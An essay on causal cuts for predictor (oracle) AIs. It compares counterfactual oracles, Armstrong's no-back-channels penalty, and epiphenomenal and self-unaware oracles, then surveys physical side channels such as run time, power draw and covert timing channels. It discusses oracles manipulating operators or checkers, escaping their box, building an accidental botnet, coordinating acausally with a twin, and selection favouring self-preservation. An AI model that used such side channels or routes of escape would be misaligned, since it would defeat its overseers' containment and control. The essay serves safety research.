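# Physical and computational side channels around a predictor's causal cut

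## What a causal cut is, and which effects it leaves in place

A predictor is an AI system whose job is to state what will happen or what is true, not to bring anything about. Older writing on AI safety calls much the same thing an oracle, a system confined to answering questions. Such a system is appealing because it acts on the world only through its answers, and people remain free to decide what to do with them. But if a predictor scores better when its forecasts come true, and those forecasts affect what happens, it can gain by influencing events as well as by foreseeing them.

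One proposed repair is a causal cut, a rule that makes the predictor's objective ignore influence along chosen causal routes, usually those leading from its output to the event it predicts. The rule covers only the routes its designers specified. The computer running the predictor also takes time, draws power, gives off heat and radio waves, leaves records and costs money, and any of these might affect the predicted event through an unspecified route.

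### Why a score for accuracy can reward influence

Suppose a respected question-answering system forecasts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors read the forecast and lose confidence, and the company fails. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show how a system that only answers questions can still affect the world. The forecast is a self-fulfilling prediction. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* gives four conditions for such a prediction: people find it credible enough to use, they use it, the situation is sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome follows.

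Machine-learning researchers call the wider phenomenon performative prediction. It includes forecasts that defeat themselves, as can happen when a navigation service names the fastest road and drivers fill it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses D(θ) for the data that the world produces after a model with parameters θ is deployed. The model's performative risk is its expected error on D(θ). Since θ determines both the forecasts and the data, changing θ can lower the risk either by improving the forecasts or by shifting the world towards something easier to forecast.

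Ordinary scoring rules reward the shift. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only honest reports maximise the expected score when the report cannot affect the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that all such rules also give higher expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme. For example, the logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If a company has a 50 per cent chance of failing, an honest forecaster expects a score of about −0.69. If the chance is 90 per cent, the expected score rises to about −0.33, and it is the same if the chance is 10 per cent. A forecaster who can influence the company therefore gains by making its fate more certain, whether that means failure or survival.

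A good record after deployment does not rule this out. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they don't get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it better. They die sooner as a result, and the model separates long from short survivors at least as well as before. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that one can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass demanding tests of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

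### Causal diagrams and the incentive to control

Designers who want to remove the reward for influence need to specify which influence they mean. They usually do this with a causal diagram, in which arrows between variables represent direct causal influences. In a textbook example, a burglar and a small earthquake each have an arrow to an alarm, and the alarm has an arrow to a call from the security company. Effects travel only in the direction of the arrows, so disabling the alarm affects whether the call comes but not whether there is a burglar.

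A structural causal model gives each variable in the drawing a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and a random term for whatever the drawing omits. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged.

For the bankruptcy forecaster, the causal chain runs from the answer to the investors, then to the company's fate, and then to the score. A second arrow goes directly from the answer to the score, because the score compares the answer with what happened. Designers want the predictor to influence the score through this direct arrow, and they worry about the chain through the investors.

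In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues formally define this worry as an instrumental control incentive. A system has a control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal way of behaving, choosing its decision's effect on X separately from the decision's other effects would change its expected score. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to the score. The forecaster's diagram has such a path through the company's fate. *MONA* (2025) applies the same test to show that a reinforcement learner trained on immediate reward and approval has no control incentive over later states of its environment, while an ordinary one does.

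"No incentive to control" does not rule out side effects. As Everitt and colleagues note, every optimal policy might push X in a particular direction, and there would still be no control incentive on X if no path led from X to the score. For this reason, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader notion of incentive, which includes influence that successful optimisation brings about by accident. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that a diagram can show that a system lacks an instrumental goal but never that it has one, since a path may exist but have too little effect to matter. A diagram that omits a real arrow can also wrongly show that there is no incentive.

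### How a path-specific objective makes the cut

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the most general recipe for a cut. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that travel along permitted paths of a causal diagram. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for what they call delicate parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, where nobody can write down a good reward and deliberate manipulation could easily do damage.

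To calculate a path-specific objective, the designers first pick a default action and work out what value the delicate variable would take if the system took that action. They then score each candidate action by letting everything else respond to it while the delicate variable stays at that value. If Z is the delicate variable, a the candidate action and ā the default, an ordinary objective evaluates a together with Z(a), and the path-specific one evaluates a together with Z(ā). Nothing the system does can change Z(ā), so the system cannot raise its score through Z.

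In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge that person into a river. An ordinary optimal agent does so and collects the 10. Under the path-specific objective, Farquhar and colleagues compute rewards as though the person were still on the path whatever the agent does, so barging gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The agent still responds to the delicate variable, here the person's position, but has no incentive to change it.

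The most principled way to set the reference value is to simulate what a trusted default policy would have led to. Designers can also apply a rule for how the variable tends to drift on its own, or freeze it at its present value. With any of these methods, the incentive returns if the reference value depends on the candidate action, even indirectly.

The recipe does not guarantee that Z stays unchanged. In a simulated news recommender, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a separate requirement, stability, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate variable are unlikely to harm it. They regard proving stability as an open problem.

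For a predictor, the natural thing to hold fixed is the message that people read. The reference message might be a blank page or the forecast of an older, trusted model. Designers then score the new report against what would have happened if people had seen only the reference message. They can estimate that outcome with a model or actually produce it, as with a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when its operators erase the answer unread. The rest of the time, people still read the real forecast and it still affects them, because the cut changes the predictor's objective and not the causal relationships in the world.

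### What fixing the message leaves untouched

Write the outcome as

Y = f(M, S, U)

where M is the message people read, S is everything else that running the computation does, and U is the rest of the world. For the forecaster, Y is the company's fate. S includes the length of the run, the electricity it used, the entry it left in a log and the bill that somebody paid. U holds only what the computation does not affect; anything in U that turns out to respond to the computation belongs in S. That makes S an open-ended category, defined by what is left over.

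Let c be one run of the predictor. Without a cut, the predictor's report is compared with the outcome f(M(c), S(c), U). The cut fixes the message at a reference value m₀, so the report is compared with f(m₀, S(c), U), which still depends on the run through S(c). If another run c′ would have taken longer or drawn more power, f(m₀, S(c′), U) can differ from f(m₀, S(c), U), and the cut does not remove that difference.

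A hypothetical case shows how large this effect could be. Creditors cannot read the forecasts, but they can see how long the service spends on each company, and they take a long run as a sign of trouble. A company has a 50 per cent chance of failing after a short run and an 80 per cent chance after a long one. The expected logarithmic score of an honest report is then about −0.69 after a short run and about −0.50 after a long one, even though the message is the same blank page in both cases.

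To close this gap within the objective, designers would have to score against f(m₀, s₀, U), which also sets S to a reference value. That requires either a machine that behaves identically on every run, or a list of what S contains and a model of how each item affects Y. Testing a cut is also complicated because f need not be a sum of separate effects. A delay might matter a good deal to creditors who receive a gloomy forecast but not to those who receive a blank page. Trials with the message erased could then find no effect of S even though S matters in daily use.

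Computer security has a vocabulary for such routes, though a narrower one than is needed here. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a glossary in which NIST's *Side-Channel Attack* entry covers attacks that exploit information leaking from a physical cryptosystem, for instance through timing, power consumption, or electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. That definition presupposes an attacker who wants a secret. A predictor's surroundings can respond to its heat or its bills without anyone trying to learn anything, so the terms need a wider sense:

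- A **side channel** is any route by which running a computation affects or informs the outside world other than through its intended output.
- A **covert channel** is a side channel used on purpose to send a message to a receiver who is listening for it.
- An **outward route** runs from the computation to the world.
- An **inward route** runs from the world, or from the hardware, into the computation.

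Covert channels come in two standard kinds, which NIST calls *covert timing channels* and *covert storage channels*. In a timing channel, the sender varies its own use of a shared resource so that a second party observes a change in response time. In a storage channel, the sender writes to a storage location that the second party later reads. The creditors in the invented case were reading a side channel. It would have become a covert channel only if the predictor had lengthened its runs to signal to them.

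### Three cases that need different answers

S affects Y because of how the machine and its surroundings work, but a predictor may not use this effect. Whether it does depends on how it chooses its outputs and on how its makers chose the predictor. There are three cases to distinguish.

- **(a)** S is missing from the predictor's model of the world. Planning within that model gives no reason to use S, though S still acts.
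- **(b)** The predictor's model contains S, but the cut does not list it. Planning can exploit it.
- **(c)** Nothing represents S, but selection on real results can still favour versions of the predictor that use it.

Case (a) has a human counterpart. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a worker whose picture of the job leaves out reputation, and who therefore thinks that cold calling pays better than it does. The calls still affect the firm's reputation, but the worker doesn't make them for that purpose. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal version, in which an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. A predictor with no such path through its power draw will not plan around its power draw. Its remaining influence is unaimed, and whether that is tolerable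 depends on stability. The predictor's ignorance may also not last, because a predictor good enough to forecast electricity prices or its operators' behaviour has reason to learn about data centres. Once it represents its own running costs as a cause of something it predicts, case (a) no longer describes it.

In case (b) the predictor can compare possible runs by their expected score, taking into account what each run does through S. The relevant diagram is then the one inside the predictor, which has a directed path from the computation through S and Y to the score. The designers' diagram lacks this path, so it still shows no control incentive. Hudson lists several ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes even if no training signal ever ran through them. For example, the model might search over possible predictions and pick by expected score, or a system trained entirely on historical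 data might generalise, after deployment, to a setting where it can tell that its outputs affect outcomes. Adding S to the cut is in principle a simple remedy for case (b), but it requires the designers' list to be at least as complete as the predictor's model.

Case (c) needs no planning. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated the mechanism with a small test. A learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the right answer is always zero for both. But predicting above 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero on the next round, and so perfectly predictable. Such a prediction slightly increases the learner's error now and reduces it later. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its present error, almost never made it. The researchers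 then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often did make it. The task and the error measure had not changed, and each learner was still reducing only its present error, but the copying step had favoured learners whose predictions happened to make their own future predictions easier.

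The effect in that experiment came through the prediction itself rather than through heat or timing, so it is evidence for the mechanism but not for any particular physical channel. However, the copying step selects on results regardless of what produced them, so a learner that did well because of how long its runs took would have been just as likely to spread. Adding S to the diagram of a planning predictor doesn't prevent this. The selection has to change instead, which is the idea behind consequence-invariant training, where no signal rewards or selects a predictor for what its deployed answers bring about. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also rules out choosing among saved versions of a model by the errors they make after deployment, a step many engineers would regard as routine.

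## Finding where a design makes its cut

Published designs for safe oracles cut influence in different places, so one design may block a side channel that another leaves open. Judging a design therefore requires knowing which arrows it removes and whether it removes them from the score or from the AI's own model of the world. The answer also has to hold in all three earlier cases: the predictor's model omits the side channel (a), the model includes it but the cut does not cover it (b), and selection alone favours using it (c).

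### The counterfactual oracle: a cut in the score

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to set it free, earning it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Always switching the oracle off before reading anything would remove its incentive to manipulate the operators, but also its incentive to answer correctly.

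The counterfactual oracle gets round this with an erasure event, E, which happens with some small probability. When it happens, the answer goes to an automatic checker and no person ever sees it. The checker waits for the truth to emerge and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On every other occasion the operators shut the oracle down with zero reward and only then read the answer. Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer, and I_E a marker that equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

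R = I_E × Score(F, o)

where Score is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². With that rule, the expected score on an erased occasion splits into two parts:

−(mean of F given E − o)² − (variance of F given E)

The oracle does best on the first part by reporting the mean of F given E, which is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it. Since nobody reads o on the occasions that count, Armstrong and O'Rourke treat F as independent of o in those cases, so making the answer more persuasive doesn't raise the oracle's score.

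A side channel enters through the second part. The way the oracle runs its computation might alter the variance of F on erased occasions, even though its answer cannot. If a longer computation makes F easier to predict, the variance falls and the expected reward rises. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming a perfect box around the oracle, so that "the AI can only affect the world through its answers". They were studying the danger that remains once the physical problem is solved, so their safety argument is not evidence that it has been solved.

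The design has other conditions that matter for a real machine. It fails if the oracle can manipulate the checker, which reads the answer on exactly the occasions that earn a reward. It also requires that the operators not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might foresee this, and its forecast would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. People's reaction to the erasure would reopen a route that the cut was supposed to close.

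Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scoring scheme on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. In erased rounds, each company earned a fixed profit. In the other rounds, it earned 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the network's prediction, so a company with a fixed profit of 6 and a predicted profit of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in erased rounds but not in the others, because it had learned to forecast profits unaffected by its predictions, and actual profits in the other rounds were 30 per cent higher. The experiment shows that the scoring works as intended, but it could not have revealed a side channel because the simulated companies responded only to the prediction.

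In case (a), a counterfactual oracle does not plan to use the side channel, though the channel can still change F. In case (b), it can choose among possible runs for the one that makes F most predictable. If it can't tell beforehand which answers the operators will erase, it will do this on every run, including those whose answers people read. Case (c) is also open to the side channel. The oracle learns only from erased occasions, but the scores on those occasions reflect what really happened, including side effects. A process that keeps whichever version scores best could therefore keep one that happens to affect F through the way it runs.

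### The no-back-channels penalty: a cut around everything except the message

Armstrong's earlier essay *Reduced impact AI*, subtitled "no back channels", reverses the arrangement. The AI may influence the world through its message but is penalized for influencing it in any other way. In the essay's example, a comet is heading for Earth and governments have built a giant laser on the Moon. They ask an AI for the coordinates to aim it at. Nobody has seriously confined the AI, yet it supplies the coordinates, does nothing else and switches itself off.

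The penalty starts from a simple test of whether someone had much effect on the world: come back in 50 years and look for any evidence that they existed. Armstrong imagines a slice across the future, for instance every point 50 years from now, thickened to a metre. Nothing can get from today to a date 60 years away without crossing it. S stands for all the data in that slice, a slightly blurred record of the position and velocity of every particle. (The letter stood earlier for the side effects of a run. In Armstrong's formula it means only this data.)

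The AI also needs a definition of the world without it. A single event X, such as an electron travelling down a wire, turns the AI on. There is a tiny chance that X fails, written ¬X, and then the AI never runs. If B is the background knowledge available beforehand, the ratio

P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B)

compares how probable the data in the slice are if the AI ran with how probable they are if it did not. A ratio near 1 means that the slice holds little evidence either way. A ratio of 1,000 means that the data favour the AI's having run by a thousand to one.

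Since the slice lies in the future, the AI can only estimate the ratio. Armstrong distinguishes P, an idealised reasoner with almost unlimited time and memory, from P′, the limited reasoner that the AI has. For each possible action, the AI uses P′ to estimate what P would conclude from the resulting slice. To give the AI a chance of leaving no trace, the designers put it in a private room, overwrite its memory after an hour and shake the room vigorously. An AI that cared only about the ratio would do nothing, so Armstrong gives it a goal U, bounded between 0 and 1, and subtracts the expected ratio multiplied by a weight λ.

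That still rules out the laser, because coordinates that save the planet leave overwhelming evidence of the AI. So Armstrong adds the message O to both halves:

P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, O, B)

The ratio now measures how much more somebody who already knew the message would learn from the slice. The AI receives no penalty for the planet's survival, because the laser would have hit the comet wherever the coordinates came from. It would still receive a large penalty if a robot slipped out of the room.

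The lower half describes an odd situation, in which the AI never ran and yet its message exists. Armstrong gives this a physical meaning by supposing that, if X fails, the output wire is connected to an excited, noisy gas whose random fluctuations type out the message. This is fantastically unlikely, but the ratio takes the message as given and so the unlikelihood drops out. Daniel Dewey noticed a remaining problem. Anyone who saw a coherent message and knew that X had failed would suspect that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had turned the AI on. Armstrong therefore replaced O in the lower half with Õ, which means the same message typed by the gas and by nothing else:

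P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, Õ, B)

A commenter doubted that this settles the matter. Random noise produces a particular 100-byte message about once in 10²⁴¹ attempts, so almost any other explanation is more probable, even that aliens steered the gas. An AI that reached such a conclusion would be comparing the real world with a bizarre one, and minimising the difference between them might not keep its real impact small. The commenter suggested asking for one bit at a time, which makes noise a far less improbable explanation.

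### How far the penalty reaches

This design is attractive for handling side channels because nobody has to list them. The slice would record the effects of the machine's heat, its electricity bill, its log entries and people's reactions to all of these, so the penalty can apply to each of them, including any the designers didn't think of. When one commenter asked what this added to an ordinary sealed box, another pointed out that a computer with no network connection is still coupled to its surroundings by sound and electromagnetic waves. Armstrong described the penalty as an epistemic box instead of a physical one. A cleverer AI should be better at finding its own leaks, and the penalty gives it a reason to avoid them.

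The protection extends only as far as the AI's model of physics is correct. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a later account of the approach, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) stress that the AI calculates the penalty with its own probability modules. If those modules contain nothing about the radio waves that memory chips emit, the estimated ratio will stay the same however strong the waves are. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry about an AI that modifies P′. If its designers have defined P′ sloppily, for example as the output of a particular box, then physically altering the box changes the penalty.

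Vanessa Kosoy raised a related difficulty in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). A safe mathematical oracle can solve the aiming problem if people already have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid. But if the AI has to work out the physics itself, rewarding it for a correct coordinate may lead it to exploit an unintended mechanism of influence. The penalty partly addresses this, since the AI's estimate of the slice can also take into account any mechanism it understands well enough to plan with.

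Even with perfect physics, the penalty discourages side channels but doesn't rule them out. In the earlier example, creditors watch run times, and we can ignore the message for simplicity. The company's chance of failing is 80 per cent after a long run and 50 per cent after a short run or if the AI never runs. The forecast's score is 1 − (F − o)², where F is 1 if the company fails and 0 if it survives. An honest forecaster expects to score 0.75 after a short run and 0.84 after a long one. If the slice still shows whether the company failed, the ratio after a long run is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when it fails and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when it survives, which averages 1.36. After a short run it is 1. The long run raises the expected score by 0.09 and the expected penalty by 0.36λ, so the AI does better with the long run whenever λ is below 0.25.

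Nobody knows how to set the weight λ safely. Armstrong and Levinstein describe designers who start with a very large λ and lower it in small steps. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, then become dangerous at the next one without ever having been both safe and useful.

Some effects escape the penalty. Armstrong notes that an AI in a room through which paperclips constantly pour could add a few more without leaving anything detectable after 50 years, and he presents this as useful work that the penalty would allow. This is a problem for a predictor of next week's events, because a side channel might influence the event without leaving a detectable trace in the slice. Critics of the essay raised a more extreme case, in which the AI acts without restraint for 49 years and spends the last year removing the traces. Defenders replied that it would also have to recover the light that had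 already left the solar system. One fix they discussed, a thicker slice that begins only an hour after the AI starts, would help with small effects as well as this extreme case.

Armstrong and Levinstein discuss another version of the penalty, which compares the probable values of millions or billions of measurements, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, with and without the AI. The designers have to leave out the AI's own electricity consumption, since it shows directly whether the AI was on. They can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is likely to be too small to distinguish from the noise. But then the AI can vary its power draw within that noise without being penalized.

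The definition of the message, O, also matters. One commenter warned that an AI might hide extra information in the widths of the electrical pulses that carry its coordinates. If O means the coordinates alone, the penalty applies to any effects of the pulse widths. If O means everything on the wire, the pulse widths are part of the permitted channel, which Armstrong calls intrinsically unsafe.

### The dispute over shuffling electrons

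Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more basic doubt about whether any penalty of this kind can work for an AI that runs on real hardware. He was commenting on an earlier Armstrong post, *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, which proposed penalising differences between the likely futures with and without an AI. Yudkowsky argued that physics is unstable, so even a different pattern of transistor firings has larger and larger effects over time. An AI with a heavy penalty on such effects might use enormous power to force the world back onto the course it would otherwise have taken. If the designers instead declared one action the harmless default, the AI would always take that action. It could then exploit whatever the default left unspecified, such as the radiation from its circuits and the timing of its display.

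Another commenter replied that the penalty compares the AI's beliefs. Shuffling electrons may well decide whether a hurricane forms, but the AI cannot tell which shuffle leads to the hurricane, so it gives the hurricane the same probability either way. In the commenter's toy model, a hurricane occurs when an odd number of a million tiny events happen, so changing any one event always reverses the outcome. But if just 1,000 of the other events each have a 1 per cent chance of differing from the AI's best guess, changing one event moves the AI's probability of a hurricane by only about two in a billion. According to the post, the AI should likewise estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract. If it estimated the difference directly, it would report a large impact because it would know that some hurricane would move, even though it had no idea where.

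Yudkowsky answered with a story in which an oracle says that a certain program halts. The sight of the answer makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. A third participant proposed a more realistic chain, but the two sides never agreed. In that chain, the answer amounts to a proof of a theorem, which leads to new applied physics and then to a new energy technology.

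The reply to Yudkowsky about electrons seems right. The research group AI Impacts likewise argues that chaos makes it unworkable to plan a path from a slight change in somebody's tone of voice to nanofactories. An AI can't aim for an effect it can't predict. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly don't count it as high impact when an AI's choice of breakfast for a capricious voter happens to swing a close election.

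But many side channels aren't chaotic. A service that regularly takes longer on weak companies, or costs its owner more when it is uncertain, has steady effects that a good model can predict. The penalty should register those effects, which are also the ones an AI could exploit. Yudkowsky's opponent conceded that in simple cases good hardware containment would do much the same as the penalty.

In case (a), neither the penalty nor the AI's planning accounts for the side channel. The design is strongest in case (b), because the AI's own model replaces the designers' list, though the AI can still benefit from small or short-lived effects. In case (c), a version of the AI might do well through a route that is missing from its model of physics, and its own estimate of the penalty would not reveal the problem.

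### The epiphenomenal oracle: a cut in the AI's beliefs about its actions

*Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) moves the cut into the AI's model of itself. SilentCal, a self-described amateur who labelled the idea "likely wrong", proposed an oracle that is certain it is epiphenomenal, meaning that its actions can affect neither the world it observes nor its own internal state. It can still reason about cause and effect in the outside world. It writes correct answers because doing so is one of its basic goals, and it expects those answers to have no effects.

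The idea makes use of a known defect in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfectly rational agent. AIXI's model of the world does not include the machine it runs on, so it cannot work out that dropping an anvil on that machine would stop it from functioning. Researchers call this the anvil problem. It is disastrous for a robot, but an oracle has few chances to damage its own machine, and the same defect would keep it from seeing any point in escape.

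When a reader asked how the epiphenomenal design differed from the counterfactual oracle, SilentCal replied that the counterfactual design deals with unsafe answers but not side channels, because it "puts no constraints on how it gets that answer". This follows from the scoring formula, which cuts only o off from F. The epiphenomenal design instead constrains the model that the AI plans with, so it covers everything the AI does, including the steps it takes to reach an answer.

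The main example is an accidental escape. The oracle needs the result of a calculation too long for its own hardware. By chance it exploits some side channel and creates a global botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which does the calculation and returns the result. A normal AI would learn that exploiting the side channel works, but an epiphenomenal one cannot draw that conclusion and has to explain why the right answer arrived in some other way. SilentCal expects it to conclude that the outside world contains a physical AI just like itself, which is the nearest it can get to the truth. It might even work out what hardware that other AI runs on and how to exploit it, yet still consider any attempt of its own futile.

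The twin creates a new danger because the oracle may reason that two identical minds make identical choices, and it may want the twin to break out and fetch more computing power. It could then choose the actions it wants the twin to take, and so take those actions itself. Philosophers call this acausal cooperation because each party acts on the correlation between their choices, not on any effect that one has on the other. SilentCal proposes an oracle that follows causal decision theory and so counts only what its own actions would cause. Such an oracle would like the twin to break out but would not spend processing time on an attempt it considers useless. It would expect the twin to reason the same way, so neither would try. SilentCal identified this as the part that probably needs more work.

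The design also leaves the message unsafe. The oracle sees people acting on the twin's forecasts, which are actually the oracle's own, and searches for the forecast that is most accurate given that reaction. It could predict a bankruptcy because it expects the twin to predict one and investors to panic. SilentCal therefore recommended adding a separate safeguard for answers, such as Armstrong and O'Rourke's. Combining the two makes sense because the counterfactual score covers the message and the epiphenomenal belief covers the rest of the run.

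Matthew Barnett objected that deliberately building a flaw into an AI's understanding is risky, because the flaw could make the AI behave worse if it got out. SilentCal thought an escaped AI with a sound understanding would be about as bad, and worried more that the flaw would correct itself. The oracle might build a helper program that needs no belief about its own effects, because it tries random things and repeats whatever works.

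SilentCal admits that the same problem applies to the oracle itself. The design can't work with a system that learns by trying things at random and repeating what gets results, but an explicitly probabilistic reasoner like AIXI would be suitable. So the epiphenomenal oracle handles case (b) if its belief holds and it does not coordinate with its imagined twin. It may know all about the side channel and still see no use for it. In effect, the design is meant to make case (a) permanent, though the side channel still has effects. It offers no protection against case (c), and most of today's AI systems are trained by a process that adjusts them according to their results.

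### The self-unaware oracle: a cut in self-knowledge

An epiphenomenal oracle's model of the world includes the oracle itself but misrepresents its powers. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes proposed a system that has no concept of itself. It builds a model of the world by learning to predict hidden pieces of its input data, possibly everything on the internet. Its own machinery has no special status in the model. If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from the news that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but it never identifies the project as itself. Its operators phrase their questions in the third person, for example by asking for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer in the next ten years.

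According to Byrnes, a system needs two kinds of knowledge before it can learn to affect the world through its own decisions. It has to know what it is doing, such as writing a 0 into a certain register, and what follows from that, such as programmers reading the register and changing their behaviour. A commenter suggested that it would be enough to keep information about the system out of its data, but doubted that anyone could. The commenter had worked for an advertising company that removed personal details from its records well enough to meet the European legal standard, yet staff could still narrow any customer down to about three people. Byrnes agreed that keeping such information out was very hard and chose instead to stop the system from knowing what it is doing, which is a problem of hardware and software security.

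Byrnes suggested labelling some variables as world-model and others as self-knowledge, then using formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, to show that the two never mix. A race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, could break this separation by letting the machine's physical timing leak into the world-model. This is an inward route, whereas the penalty and the epiphenomenal belief mainly concern outward ones. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, a follow-up by Byrnes, gives the example of a memory chip that takes longer to read a 1 than a 0. A learning algorithm with access to timing information would certainly find this pattern and use it. Byrnes considered this harmless in itself and fixable by good security practice. It is more serious for the self-unaware design, because the cut is meant to exclude information about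 how the machine is running. Deterministic execution would help, though one commenter noted that graphics processors are not deterministic.

Rohin Shah accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but objected in the comments that "we have no idea how to do this". Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training a system to predict favours acquiring that knowledge. Byrnes had offered three examples of self-unaware systems: an idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power, a descendant of the language model GPT-2, and an algorithm modelled on the human neocortex. Shah thought the last two could easily become self-aware and noted that the third sounded like a description of a human being. Shah also saw no way to tell in advance whether a given system would stay unaware.

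Byrnes replied that even systems with a sense of self do not model themselves perfectly. The world-model only has to lack a modest belief, roughly "I am a predictive world-model, probably running on some hardware somewhere". If a search over a huge space of possible world-models is done properly, the best model it finds might lack this belief and be unable to recognise the links between its own processing and the world, however blatant they are. Byrnes did not say how to ensure this. After further thought, Byrnes conceded that the idealised reasoner was not an obvious example either, and described the whole post as brainstorming.

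Commenters in the thread also discussed what can happen without self-knowledge. One pointed out that evolution has no concept of itself but still produces things that preserve themselves and gather resources. Another imagined many prediction projects, some of which happen to be biased in ways that help them avoid being shut down. Over time, most of the surviving projects would be biased, even though no oracle had planned it.

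Byrnes answered by separating two kinds of optimisation. In Level-1 optimisation, a system first takes a useful action by chance and then repeats it, as a population of bacteria does. In Level-2 optimisation, foresight makes the action more common from the start, as in humans. A system without self-knowledge cannot do Level-2 optimisation through real-world routes, because it cannot connect its own operations with their physical consequences. Byrnes had at first placed the self-unaware oracle below both levels, where self-preserving actions occur only by chance. Later in the exchange, Byrnes accepted that Level-1 optimisation through real-world routes is always possible, but argued that it is much easier to control.

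That concession leaves case (c) open. The design does not specify how much Level-1 optimisation the training allows, and whether such optimisation really is easy to control depends on that amount. In case (b), the self-unaware oracle's model may include the facts that data centres heat rivers and affect electricity prices, but the oracle cannot use them to plan unless self-knowledge leaks in. In case (a), the oracle does not use the side channel, though the channel still has its physical effects.

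About two weeks after the original post, Byrnes replaced the proposal in a follow-up. Byrnes now thought that cutting off self-knowledge might make it harder to build a good model of the world, since it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. Byrnes now also thought that the right restrictions on training and use could make a predictor safe even if it was self-aware.

The four designs differ most in case (b), and none of them closes case (c).

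| Design | What it cuts, and where | (a) The model omits the side channel | (b) The model includes it, but the cut does not list it | (c) Selection favours using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The answer's effect on the outcome, in the score | No planned use, but the side channel can still change the scored outcome | Open: the oracle can choose runs that make the outcome more predictable | Open: scores from erased occasions include side effects |
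| No-back-channels penalty | All influence outside the permitted message, in the AI's estimate of a future slice | No planned use and no penalty | Mostly covered without a list, if the effect would show in the slice and λ is high enough | Open wherever the AI's physics misses the route |
| Epiphenomenal oracle | All effects of the AI's own actions, in its beliefs | No planned use, but the side channel still acts | Closed while the belief holds and the AI does not cooperate with its imagined twin | Open, as SilentCal admits |
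| Self-unaware oracle | Knowledge of its own existence and operations, in its world-model | No planned use, but the side channel still acts | Closed while no self-knowledge leaks in | Open: Byrnes accepts that a system can still repeat lucky accidents |

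## Listing the signals a computer gives off: timing, power, heat, radio waves and sound

All four designs leave some side effects of a run in place, so anyone judging a cut on a real machine needs to know what they are. Computer security research is a good starting point because researchers there have spent decades measuring the signals that computers give off by accident. But a signal matters for a predictor only if it changes the predicted event, and the signals that carry the most data are often the least likely to do so.

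### Running time and network traffic

A program's running time depends on its data. The program may skip steps that some inputs don't need, read one number from fast memory and another from slow memory, or use instructions that take longer for some values. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that these differences can reveal an entire secret key.

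The target computes yˣ mod n, the remainder after dividing yˣ by n. Here x is the secret key, and the attacker knows y and n. A simple program works through the key one bit at a time. If the bit is 1, it multiplies its running result by y. If the bit is 0, it skips that step. Either way, it then squares the result. The total time for a key of w bits is

T = e + t₀ + t₁ + … + t₍w₋₁₎

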